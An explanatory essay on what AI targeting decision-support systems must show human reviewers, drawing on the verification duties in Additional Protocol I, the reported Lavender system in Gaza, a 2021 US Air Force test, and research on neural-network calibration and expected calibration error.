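# What Machine Target Identifications Must Tell the People Who Review Them

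## What a machine nomination is and what the human must judge

Decision-support systems for targeting are computer programs that search sensor and intelligence data and propose people, vehicles or buildings as targets. Each proposal is called a nomination, and a human reviews it and decides whether to act on it. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), militaries regard machine-learning decision-support systems as one of the most immediately usable forms of AI, and particularly want them to shorten the time between identifying a target and acting against it.

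Faster decisions leave less time for review. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that decision-support systems raise problems as urgent as those of autonomous weapons. The systems formally preserve human authority over the use of force, but time pressure, the limits of human cognition and opaque software can together leave the human with little real part in the decision. The extent of the human's part depends on training, staffing and command, and also on what the software shows the reviewer.

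### From sensor data to approval

Suppose a drone films a road behind the front, and the army flying it has already decided that the enemy's rocket launchers are lawful targets. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls this decision legal qualification and finds few signs that states want software to make it. People decide which classes of person or object their forces may attack, and the software then looks for members of those classes.

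It starts with detection, drawing a box around something that stands out from the road and the trees. The reviewer can check that the box holds a vehicle and not a shadow or a broken wall. (Launchers that the software failed to box do not come up for review at all.)

Next, the software assigns the vehicle to a class and prints "rocket launcher" beside it, often with a number. The reviewer must then decide whether the evidence supports the label. Wolf distinguishes two kinds of evidence. Some features make a thing or person a lawful target, such as carrying munitions for an armed group. Others are proxies, which only tend to accompany those features. A uniform is usually an excellent proxy for membership of an army. A type of chassis is a weaker proxy for a launcher, since the same truck may carry flour. Where fighters wear no uniform, proxies may be the only evidence. The Lavender system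 that Israel reportedly used in Gaza rated residents on such traits.

Then someone has to establish that the object at the given coordinates is the one the software classified. This is trivial for a launcher under continuous video. Wolf points out that ordinary targeting procedures usually need only one of the two steps. Soldiers who meet an armed man must classify him as a fighter or not, and soldiers hunting a named man must confirm that they have found him. A system that picks a person out of databases before anyone knows where that person is needs both steps, and either can fail on its own. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, recounts doubts about American strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 that relied on intercepted satellite telephones. Tracing a phone locates only the phone, and its owner may have changed phones since. NATO's bombing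 of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 was also a failure of identification, because NATO mistook the embassy for a different building.

The nomination gives the reviewer a class, a position and perhaps a score, but these do not establish whether the vehicle is a lawful target now. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a military objective must contribute effectively to military action, and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The label "rocket launcher" can be correct even if the launcher is burnt out or friendly troops have captured it. The footage may be six hours old. A person whom the software correctly classifies as an enemy soldier may be a medic, or wounded and out of the fight, and the law protects both. The label also does not show which civilians are nearby.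 The approving commander has to consider them because the Protocol forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel or suspend even an approved attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one. Quéguiner stresses that this duty binds the pilot as well as the planner. If time has passed since the decision, the attackers must also update their information.

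### The duty to verify

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of the Protocol governs the review. It requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are neither civilians nor civilian objects, have no special protection, and are military objectives. Wolf thinks the rule probably also binds states as customary law, in both civil wars and wars between states.

On Quéguiner's reading, the duty sets a standard of conduct and does not guarantee a correct result. A belligerent need not own the most advanced reconnaissance equipment, but it must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it. The commander may attack only when convinced, on all the information available, that the target is military. A commander who is in doubt must first obtain more information. A bombing raid on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction, which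 requires attackers to tell civilians from military objectives. If the software's data contain grounds for doubt but the display omits them, the reviewer has no reason to seek more information.

"Feasible" usually means practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. States have argued over how to balance the two. When the United Kingdom signed the Protocol, it read the word as covering all circumstances at the time, including those relevant to the success of military operations. This seemed to allow belligerents to put their military interests first. When it ratified the Protocol, it added humanitarian considerations. Algeria's 1989 declaration, in the Dutch Treaty Database, ties feasibility to the circumstances and to the information and means available at the time.

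Wolf considers a precaution feasible when the civilians it would spare outweigh its military disadvantages, such as slower operations, extra staff or missed targets. He distinguishes this test from the proportionality rule for civilian harm. Under this test, the value of any check depends on how many errors there are to catch, so the first precaution he proposes for software that relies on proxies is to establish its error rate.

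Quéguiner holds that an attack on a specific individual requires definite knowledge of that person's name and function, which is hard to reconcile with Wolf's view that classification by proxy can never deliver more than a probability. Neither author says how much certainty is enough, and the treaty sets no numerical threshold.

Algeria's phrase about available information is also hard to apply to software. Suppose a database records that a building changed hands last year, but the reviewer's screen does not show it. A state could argue that this information was not available to the reviewer. But somebody chose what the screen would show, and Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage at which a precaution could lower the chance of attacking a civilian, well before the human operator's turn. A narrower duty, he reasons, would defeat itself. Staff might carefully establish that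 a factory is military, then order pilots to fly so high for their own safety that they cannot tell it from the civilian factories nearby. By the same reasoning, the duty would cover the design of the display.

### Scores, error rates and warnings

A confidence score is a number that a model attaches to an identification to indicate how likely it is to be right, such as the 90 percent beside "rocket launcher". A model is calibrated when its scores match its actual accuracy, so that of a hundred vehicles it labels as launchers at 90 percent, ninety are launchers. A reviewer cannot judge calibration from a single nomination, because doing so requires a record of many scored identifications and what each object turned out to be.

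The base rate is the share of all the people or objects examined that really are targets, for example one launcher among every thousand vehicles on the road. It affects how often nominations with a given score are correct. Wolf imagines ten weak proxies that together give a 90 percent probability that a person is a target, so nine in ten people who show all ten features are members of the armed group. Suppose that 45 percent of members and 5 percent of civilians show all ten. Among 10,000 people, half of them members, the software nominates 2,250 members and 250 civilians, so 90 percent of its nominations are correct. In a town of 10,000 with only 100 members, the same software nominates 45 members and 495 civilians. Eleven in twelve of those nominations are wrong, although each still carries a score of 90 percent.

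Two error rates come apart here. The false-positive rate is the fraction of non-targets that the software nominates, and it is 5 percent in both places. The false nomination share is the fraction of nominations that are wrong, and it goes from 10 percent to about 92 percent. If $b$ is the base rate, $f$ the false-positive rate and $d$ the fraction of real targets that the software finds, then

$$\text{false nomination share} = \frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b) + d\,b}$$

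The reviewer needs to know what share of nominations are wrong, since reviewers mostly see nominations and not the thousands of people the software passed over. A developer who quotes only the false-positive rate can be accurate and still leave the reviewer badly misinformed. The two measures are easy to confuse, even in careful work. Wolf defines his "rate of false positives" as a fraction of non-targets, but his examples, such as two errors in every ten classified targets, are fractions of nominations.

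A low score can have different causes. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, an article on AI in military coalitions, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) distinguish two, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, or noise uncertainty, is doubt caused by a poor or ambiguous input. For example, a launcher under a tarpaulin looks much like a cargo truck, however many launchers were in the training data. Epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance uncertainty, is doubt caused by the model's lack of relevant training, as when the enemy has fielded a new launcher and the training data contain no picture of it. A second picture from a better angle may settle the first kind of doubt but does little for the second, for which the reviewer needs a person who knows the vehicle or a different source. The boundary is not always clear, and Tomsett and colleagues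 count a noisy image as a case of epistemic uncertainty when it looks different from the training images.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use, as when a model trained on desert footage has to find the same vehicles in snow. Tomsett and colleagues expect this to be normal in coalition operations because the models are first trained on data from earlier operations, adversaries change their behaviour, and nobody has time to clean and label enough new data for retraining.

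An out-of-distribution flag warns that an input is unlike the training data, so the model's answer may mean little. It might read, for example, "rocket launcher, 90 percent, but unlike any vehicle in training". In a scenario that Tomsett and colleagues describe, the enemy begins to use a new camouflage pattern, the model's epistemic uncertainty is high, and the analyst knows to disregard its label. They add that explaining the label without giving the warning could mislead the analyst, because explanations of unfamiliar inputs may also be meaningless. A flag that examines one person at a time would miss the distribution shift in the town with 100 members, because only the base rate changed and no single resident need look unfamiliar.

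Provenance is the record of which sensors, reports and processing steps produced an identification, and when. For the launcher, it might show that drone video from 06:10 today was matched to an informant's report from last month, and that no person has checked the match since. A confidence score does not replace this record, because an identification can score 99 percent and be correct about what was in a field in March, even if the object has since moved.

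### Two ways to catch a wrong nomination

Wolf sees the human operator's job, as far as verification goes, as catching the software's errors, and he describes two ways of doing it.

In the first, the operator examines the data that the software used. Retracing the whole computation is unrealistic when many features feed into it and time is short, so in practice the operator does a plausibility test, looking at the proposed target and some of the underlying data and judging whether the target looks right. Wolf admits that it is hard to say how to conduct this test, and he comes close to calling it gut feeling. It cannot work unless the operator can see at least part of the data, and its success probably depends on the time allowed, the operator's training and working hours, and how understandable the system is. More time does not help if the software worked from a stale report, because an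 operator who reads the same report may find the nomination entirely plausible.

The second way is to check a feature that the software has not used. Operators reportedly did this with Lavender by checking that the person was male. Such a check can reveal errors that are not visible in the original data, if the feature distinguishes targets from civilians and the operator can read it reliably. The check takes time, and it leads operators to reject some real targets.

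How much either check achieves depends on the mix of civilians and members among the nominations that reach the operator. Suppose the operator checks the 540 nominations in the town against a very good additional feature, one that removes nine in ten of the civilians and only one in ten of the members. About 50 civilians and 40 members remain, so more than half of the approved targets are still wrong. In the population where half the people are members, the same check reduces the share of wrong targets to about 1 percent. An operator who does not know the mix cannot tell whether one check is enough.

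In practice, reviewers use the two ways together. Tomsett and colleagues describe an analyst who sees from an on-screen explanation that a model has classified a vehicle by its camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that this enemy paints its vehicles without regard to type, and concludes that the label may be mistaken. Reaching that conclusion required both the system's explanation and the analyst's outside knowledge.

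### When review amounts to control

Diplomats and scholars who debate autonomous weapons use the phrase "meaningful human control" for what a human must retain over the use of force. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, since a person can be present and still lack the information or the options to influence what happens. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

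The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the morally relevant reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts in the world, so that its behaviour would change if the facts did. The paper's example is an image classifier that labelled wolves and huskies correctly every time in testing. Someone then noticed that it was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, but the test pictures had the same backgrounds as the earlier ones, so the good test score concealed the problem. A reviewer of nominations therefore cannot tell from past accuracy which property the software is following.

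The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody understands both. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. In a decision-support system, the screen is one of the few places where the commanders could learn of those limits in time. The two philosophers also hold that users are obliged to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers are obliged not to make this check unduly difficult.

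Their account is more lenient than a reviewer might want. It establishes who is in control, but not whether the decision was good. It does not specify whose reasons the system must follow, and a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions.

Combined with the duty to verify, these accounts give a working test of whether a review is a real judgment. The reviewer must be able to tell right nominations from wrong ones better than they could without the software's output, and must be able to bring in facts from outside that output, take the time needed, and refuse. The first condition has to be comparative because, if nine nominations in ten are correct, a reviewer who approves everything without judging any of it is still right nine times in ten.

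A 1999 episode recounted by Quéguiner, which did not involve AI, shows what passing looks like. On 14 April, NATO aircraft had already attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia several times when planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. NATO sent a slower aircraft to look and held its fire for more than twenty minutes. It cancelled all further attacks after reports that the convoy mixed military and civilian vehicles. The planners had a relevant fact from outside the target data, time to follow it up, and the authority to stop, but Quéguiner observes that their doubts should have surfaced before the first wave.

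Only the first two of the four abilities in the test depend mainly on what the output conveys. To tell right nominations from wrong ones, a reviewer needs scores that match accuracy in the place of use, a rough idea of what share of nominations there are false, and a warning when the input is unfamiliar. To bring in outside facts, the reviewer needs the provenance and the features behind the label, because without them nobody can tell which facts would be new. Time and the ability to refuse depend mostly on the command. The EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, defines human oversight to include the ability to intervene, and an interface cannot give that ability to a reviewer whose superiors expect approvals. A clear display may save a reviewer some search time, but as Wolf notes, more time for each nomination means fewer nominations from the same staff, and the commander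 decides how many each reviewer has to get through.

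## Lavender in Gaza: a rating and a cut-off

The most detailed public account of software that nominates people as targets based on proxy features concerns Lavender, a secret system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, drew on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war.

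By their account, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost all of them from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on the records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it searched for the same features in everyone else. The army set a cut-off, and anyone with a higher rating became a potential target. At its peak the list held about 37,000 names, but its length depended on the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off could make a man a target without any new information about him. B., a senior officer, said the army attacked at a lower cut-off on days when it ran out of targets.

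About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred nominations by hand and found that 90 percent were right about the person's affiliation with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the nominations without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen a name. For suspected junior militants, the officers said, the only check left before bombing a house was whether the person was male, since the army assumed that the armed wings had no women. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, apparently listening to a voice, and did dozens a day. That adds up to well under an hour, so the checks were probably short more because the army required so little of him than because he lacked time.

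### The dispute over review

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement first published in June 2024, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. The IDF says that a person cannot be treated as a target solely because he is in the database. It says its procedures require an analyst to identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer to approve the identification, and an operational commander to decide on the strike. The statement does not mention ratings, a cut-off or the length of any review.

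When an army spokesman first distinguished between a database and a target list, SpaceWar pointed out that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of supposed Hamas members would in effect list potential targets. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the two accounts partly agree, and the important question is whether anyone analysed and vetted the names after the machine's first pass. The evidence on this consists of the army's description of its rules and accounts by Abraham's officers of what they did.

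A Washington Post investigation of December 2024, reprinted in the NZ Herald, suggests that practice was uneven. Its reporters interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Many analysts had to vet nominations, which took from three minutes to five hours. The army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to corroborate a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the outset of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This person thought it acceptable to halve the intelligence work in wartime, but objected that soldiers then sometimes skipped it entirely.

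*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says in a footnote that the early reports' claim that operators had only seconds is "likely incorrect", and attributes the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels that its commanders accepted. Its only source for this is the Post's article, which does not support so strong a conclusion. The article contradicts the idea that every review took seconds, but it also contains independent testimony about the male-only check. Practice probably varied between units and over time, and the 20-second figure is one officer's description of his own routine. The paper's point about commanders is better supported, since every account except the army's says that they chose both the cut-off and the amount of proof.

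The officers Abraham interviewed also differ about timing. Some say the sweeping approval came about two weeks into the war, while another officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. If both accounts are right, officers may have relied on the approval only briefly.

Legal review after identification adds little to verification if the file does not show how the army identified the person. RUSI, a London defence think tank, has published the view that Israeli military lawyers must sign off on every target, whether a human or an AI system generated it. But the Post reports that senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources.

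Later evidence has not settled the matter. An Associated Press investigation (Fortune, 2025) found that the army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models rose in March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level before the October attack. That figure measures how much the army used the models, but not how anyone reviewed a name. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) still found the reports difficult to verify and Lavender's exact inputs unknown.

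### What a rating of 90 could mean

Even if the reports of a rating are correct, it is unclear what the number measures. The officers Abraham cites say it expresses how likely a person is to be a militant, which would make it a probability. They also say that people with several incriminating features get high ratings, which sounds more like a count. It might also be a ranking, because an officer who headed the AI centre of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, said in a 2023 lecture that his staff rank the results of a similar system and then choose a threshold. Wolf treats the rating in one passage as each resident's probability of being an operative, and in another as a measure of how many relevant features the resident shows.

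These readings have very different consequences for a man rated 90. If the rating is a calibrated probability, nine in ten people with that rating are members.

If the rating is a percentile, a 90 means only that the man resembles known militants more than 90 percent of residents do, as do about 230,000 other people. The 37,000 names make up about 1.6 percent of the population, so everyone on the list would be rated above 98. A percentile ranking would also always put about 23,000 people in the top 1 percent, however many militants Gaza had.

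If the rating is a count, the person shows nine features out of ten, and the probability that he is a member depends on which nine. In Wolf's illustration, one combination of nine gives an 80 percent probability of membership and another gives 75 percent. Some features also count against membership, which a simple count would miss. A person with nine incriminating features may have a 90 percent probability of being a member, but if that person is also female, the probability falls to 0.1 percent.

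A reviewer cannot tell from the rating alone which of the three readings is correct. Under each one, ratings can run from 1 to 100 and tend to be highest for the people who most resemble known militants. Noticing that people with high ratings turned out to be members more often than people with low ones would not help him choose between the readings. He would need the developers' documentation, or a record of how many people at each rating really were members.

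The reported training method makes a literal reading of the rating even riskier. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the Unit 8200 lecture and believes the tool it described was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabeled learning, in which developers give the software a list of people the army already suspects and a large unlabeled population, and the software looks for patterns that pick out the suspects. The unlabeled population includes both civilians and members the army has not yet found.

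Suppose the army's list contains a fraction $c$ of all members and no civilians, and that the listed members are typical of the rest. A model that simply learns to tell listed people from everyone else then estimates

$$P(\text{listed} \mid \text{features}) = c \times P(\text{member} \mid \text{features})$$

If the army knows one member in four, someone with an 80 percent chance of being a member gets a score of 20 percent. The model still ranks people in the right order, so it can help decide whom to investigate first, but its scores can't be read as probabilities of membership unless someone estimates $c$ and corrects for it. It is not public whether Lavender's developers did this. The assumption that listed members are typical looks doubtful too, because B. told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and most of the 37,000 were supposedly junior.

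### Ninety percent of a list

The 90 percent figure has a clearer meaning than the rating, but it is an average over the whole list. Suppose that 30,000 of the 37,000 names rest on strong evidence and 97 percent of them are right, while the other 7,000 barely clear the cut-off and only 60 percent are right. The strong group then contains 900 errors and the weak group 2,800, for a total of 3,700, or 10 percent of the list. A name from the weak group is about thirteen times as likely to be wrong as one from the strong group, but a reviewer who knows only the average has no reason to treat them differently.

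Moving the cut-off makes the average less useful. Imagine that the army took its sample when the list held 20,000 names, then lowered the cut-off until it held 37,000, and that 70 percent of the added names were right. About 7,100 names would now be wrong, or 19 percent of the list, while officers could go on quoting an error rate of 10 percent. Abraham does not report which cut-off was in force when the army took its sample. (A change in the base rate could have a similar effect even if nobody touched the cut-off.)

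The size of the sample is a smaller problem. If analysts checked 300 names and found 270 right, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names out of 37,000.

The analysts' definition of a correct identification matters more. They were checking for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, and that this made the software more likely to select civilians. If the analysts used a similarly loose definition, some of the people in the "correct" 90 percent were civilians. It is also unclear what information the analysts consulted. If they used the same phone records as the software, they probably repeated some of its mistakes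 and counted them as correct.

B. defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right about that comparison, and Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software must make more false identifications than people do. An average error rate is a sensible basis for choosing between two methods for a whole campaign. But the duty to verify under Article 57 applies to each attack, and an average does not help a reviewer identify which names are wrong.

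### The evidence behind a rating

To find them, the reviewer has to examine the proxy features that produced the rating. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes a "target machine" much like Lavender. Its examples of incriminating features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. According to the Post, Lavender also raised a person's score if his name appeared in Hamas files.

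Two men could both be rated 85. The first man's name appears in Hamas files, and he shares a WhatsApp group with a known squad commander. The second has moved four times, changed his phone twice and often calls a cousin in Hamas. The war could explain much of the second man's record, because bombing displaces families, and one of Abraham's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. A reviewer who saw only the ratings would treat the men alike, but one who could also see which features had raised each rating could allow for the effects of the war, and would probably want more evidence about the second man.

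The reviewer also needs to know where each feature came from. If the evidence of group membership, suspicious calls and changes of address all came from one phone, all three depend on a single assumption about who carries it. Abraham's sources said that Lavender had wrongly flagged people who used a device that once belonged to an operative, as well as militants' relatives, police officers, civil defence workers, and residents who shared an operative's name and nickname. B. said that most of its mistakes arose when an operative had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. A display that gave the source and date of each feature would let a reviewer see when the whole case rested on one phone whose owner nobody had confirmed for months. The earlier requirement of two pieces of human-derived intelligence offered some protection against this error, provided neither piece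 relied on the phone.

The screen should show evidence against membership separately. Wolf's example of the female suspect shows that one contrary fact can outweigh nine incriminating ones. A civil defence salary might be such a fact for a man whose calls resemble a militant's. A reviewer who sees only the total cannot tell whether the software weighed the salary and still gave him 85, or never had the payroll. The screen would therefore have to show whether the army looked for contrary evidence and found none, or never looked.

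Some of this information was apparently available, since the Post reports that an analyst could double-click to see what had led to a prediction. But if Abraham's officers are right, the army did not require reviewers to look at it. One former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports for commanders knew which findings came from software. Reviewers need this evidence whether or not Abraham's account is accurate. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, analysts would have to understand the tools even if, as the army maintains, the tools only help to manage intelligence and output correlations.

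### What the male check could catch

If the reported figures are accurate, 10 percent of the 37,000 names, or 3,700, are wrong. If we assume, purely for illustration, that 5 percent of the people wrongly listed are women and that reviewers recognise all of them, the check removes 185 names. That leaves 3,515 wrong names among 36,815, or about 9.5 percent. At 20 seconds a name, the review takes about 206 hours, a little over an hour for each error found.

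The result depends heavily on the assumed share of women. If half of the people wrongly listed were women, the check would lower the error rate to about 5.3 percent. So high a share seems unlikely, because the software selected people who resembled known militants and may already have used sex as a feature. The check may also have had no women left to remove, since four of the sources in the Guardian's version of the story, which Ednews reposted, describe the 37,000 as Palestinian men.

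Listening to a voice may have helped reviewers more than reading a database entry, because they could tell if an operative's wife now had his phone, though not if his son or brother had it, which B. said was the more common mistake. The sources told Abraham that there was no mechanism to detect civilian men whom Lavender had wrongly marked.

A more useful check would use outside evidence to distinguish members from the civilians the software tends to confuse with them, such as a human source who says the man belongs to a fighting unit, or a payroll record showing that he works for the civil defence service. It would also need to confirm who is carrying the phone now. Confirming identity is not enough. Soldiers told to find people Lavender had flagged compared photographs taken inside homes with images in its database. One soldier told the Post that the matches seemed accurate, but some of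 his colleagues worried that nobody had corroborated that the people were active members.

Even if reviewers never rejected a real member by mistake, they would have to catch just over half of the errors to reduce the share of wrong names from 10 percent to 5, and about nine in ten to reduce it to 1 percent.

If the army assigned 100 reviewers who each worked 12 hours a day, they could get through 37,000 names in about two hours at 20 seconds each. At half an hour each they would need about 15 days, and at five hours, the top of the Post's range, about five months. Commanders could shorten the list by raising the cut-off, but they would miss real targets. In another of Wolf's examples, people who show every feature have a 99 percent probability of being members, but a list restricted to them misses half of all members. If the software marked names close to the cut-off and names whose features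 all come from one phone, reviewers could instead spend most of their time on those.

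## The 2021 Air Force test: 90 percent confident, 25 percent correct

It is unclear whether Lavender's ratings were probabilities, but a public report on one experimental US Air Force targeting program gives both its confidence and its accuracy. Major General Daniel Simpson, then the service's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described the program in December 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that it did well at first, with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from nearly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, although its stated confidence was 90 percent. He found the confidence more worrying than the accuracy, and blamed the Air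 Force for supplying the wrong training data.

Simpson's remarks are the only public record of the test. They don't give the number of images, the type of model or the accuracy on the first sensor's data. They also don't define "right", so a missile the program overlooked may or may not have counted as an error. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed, so it is impossible to tell which change caused the poor result.

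Air Force Magazine (2021) listed the story on 13 December in Defense One's own words, but other accounts changed it. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* changed the missile to a surface-to-air one and called the 90 percent a "confidence interval", which is a range around an estimate. UNDEF's *Problemas en reconocimiento de blancos por parte de la inteligencia artificial*, a digest from Argentina's defence university, treats the 90 percent as the program's performance in good conditions. In March 2026, Military Times was still citing the figures and described them as accuracy "in real conditions", though Simpson had described a test.

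Some of this confusion is understandable, because Simpson's 90 percent could mean several things. The program may have given every identification a score of about 90 percent, or its scores may have varied and averaged 90 percent. The figure could also be the whole program's success rate in earlier tests, which is how Defense One's headline reads. If so, the program may not have given each missile a score, and the mistake was to assume that the old success rate still applied.

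### How a network can be confidently wrong

Simpson did not say what kind of model the program used. Software that recognises objects in images usually relies on a neural network, which can easily give a wrong answer a high confidence score.

Suppose a network knows three classes: missile launcher, cargo truck and tank. For each image it computes one raw output per class, known as a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, the probability of that class is

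$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 4, 1.5 and 0.5 become 90, 7 and 3 percent. The network labels the image "missile launcher" with a confidence score of 90 percent.

Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 100 percent. No share is reserved for "none of these", so even when the image shows a school bus, the network has to divide the full 100 percent among launcher, truck and tank. The division also discards information, since only the differences between the logits affect the result. Logits of −2, −4.5 and −5.5 give the same 90 percent. An image with low logits for every class can therefore get the same score as one with a high logit for "launcher".

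An unfamiliar image can also produce extreme logits, because training adjusts the network's outputs on the training images and the network extrapolates everywhere else. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, a common component that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. These networks divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions and compute a linear function (plus a constant) in each. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves, and from there the differences between the logits grow steadily. Doubling the logits in the example raises the top score from 90 to 99 percent, and tripling them raises it to 99.9 percent. Hein and colleagues prove that, under a very mild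 condition, the top score approaches 100 percent for almost every starting input.

The theorem shows that nothing in the design of these networks makes the score fall as inputs become less familiar. It does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum, and it does not prove that a missile seen from overhead must get a high score. Hein and colleagues also show that a different design, the radial basis function network, which compares each input with the training examples, gives scores that approach an even split between the classes far from the training data. Another remedy is to add a class for everything else. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, with a suitable extra class, confidence in the original classes cannot grow without limit.

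Training also pushes scores up. Developers usually train a classifier to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. For a correctly labelled launcher, this loss is 0.105 at a score of 90 percent and 0.010 at 99 percent, so training can reduce the loss by raising the score even though the label was already right. A wrong answer at 99 percent produces a loss of at least 4.6, which pushes scores down. But once the network labels nearly every training image correctly, almost no wrong answers remain to have that effect.

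Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, saw this happen late in the training of a 110-layer network. Its loss on test images got worse while its error rate on the same images fell from 29 to 27 percent, which means its probability estimates got worse even as it chose the right label more often. The researchers also found that overconfidence tended to increase with deeper and wider networks, and with less weight decay, a technique that keeps a network's internal parameters small. They did not claim to have proved that these features caused the overconfidence.

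### Measuring the gap

To measure calibration, an analyst takes scored identifications of objects whose true class is known, sorts them into bins by score, such as 80 to 90 percent and 90 to 100 percent, and calculates the accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots this accuracy against the score. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. The diagram does not show how many identifications are in each bin, so a large gap between score and accuracy may come from only a few objects.

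Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ identifications sorted into $M$ bins, where bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ of them,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction of identifications in the bin that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average score.

Suppose a program makes 100 identifications. It scores 60 of them at 90 percent and gets 48 right (80 percent). It scores the other 40 at 60 percent and gets 28 right (70 percent). The score and the accuracy differ by 0.10 in each bin, so the ECE is 0.10. Comparing only the average score, 78 percent, with the overall accuracy, 76 percent, would make the program look almost perfectly calibrated.

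If the Air Force program gave every identification a score of 90 percent, they all fall into one bin, and the ECE is

$$|0.25 - 0.90| = 0.65$$

If the scores varied and averaged 90 percent, the ECE is at least 0.65, because the weighted average of the bin gaps cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. If the 90 percent was an old success rate, the ECE is unknown.

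For comparison, most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10, and the highest was 0.165. But their test images, unlike the Air Force's, came from the same source as the training data.

ECE has weaknesses that matter to a reviewer of nominations. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) explains that sorting scores into bins tends to make the estimate too low, while having few objects in each bin tends to make it too high. The number of bins can therefore affect which of two programs ranks better. ECE also averages over all scores, although reviewers mostly see the high ones. A program could be well calibrated on thousands of ordinary trucks and badly overconfident on the few dozen vehicles that it nominates. Guo and colleagues suggest reporting the largest gap in any bin when errors have serious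 consequences. For nominations, the gap in the bins above the cut-off would be more informative.

### What later models changed

Not all neural networks show the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models from 16 families and found that some of the newest and most accurate were also among the best calibrated. Their calibration still worsened as the images became more blurred or otherwise corrupted, but more slowly than in older models.

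Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer models are underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2 percent of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094 because its confidence scores were too low. As the researchers corrupted the images, the newer models' accuracy fell towards their scores, which lowered their ECE. This result depended on the kind of image, so it offers only limited reassurance about failures like the one in Simpson's test. On four sets of medical images, a model's architecture mattered more than whether it was an older or newer model.

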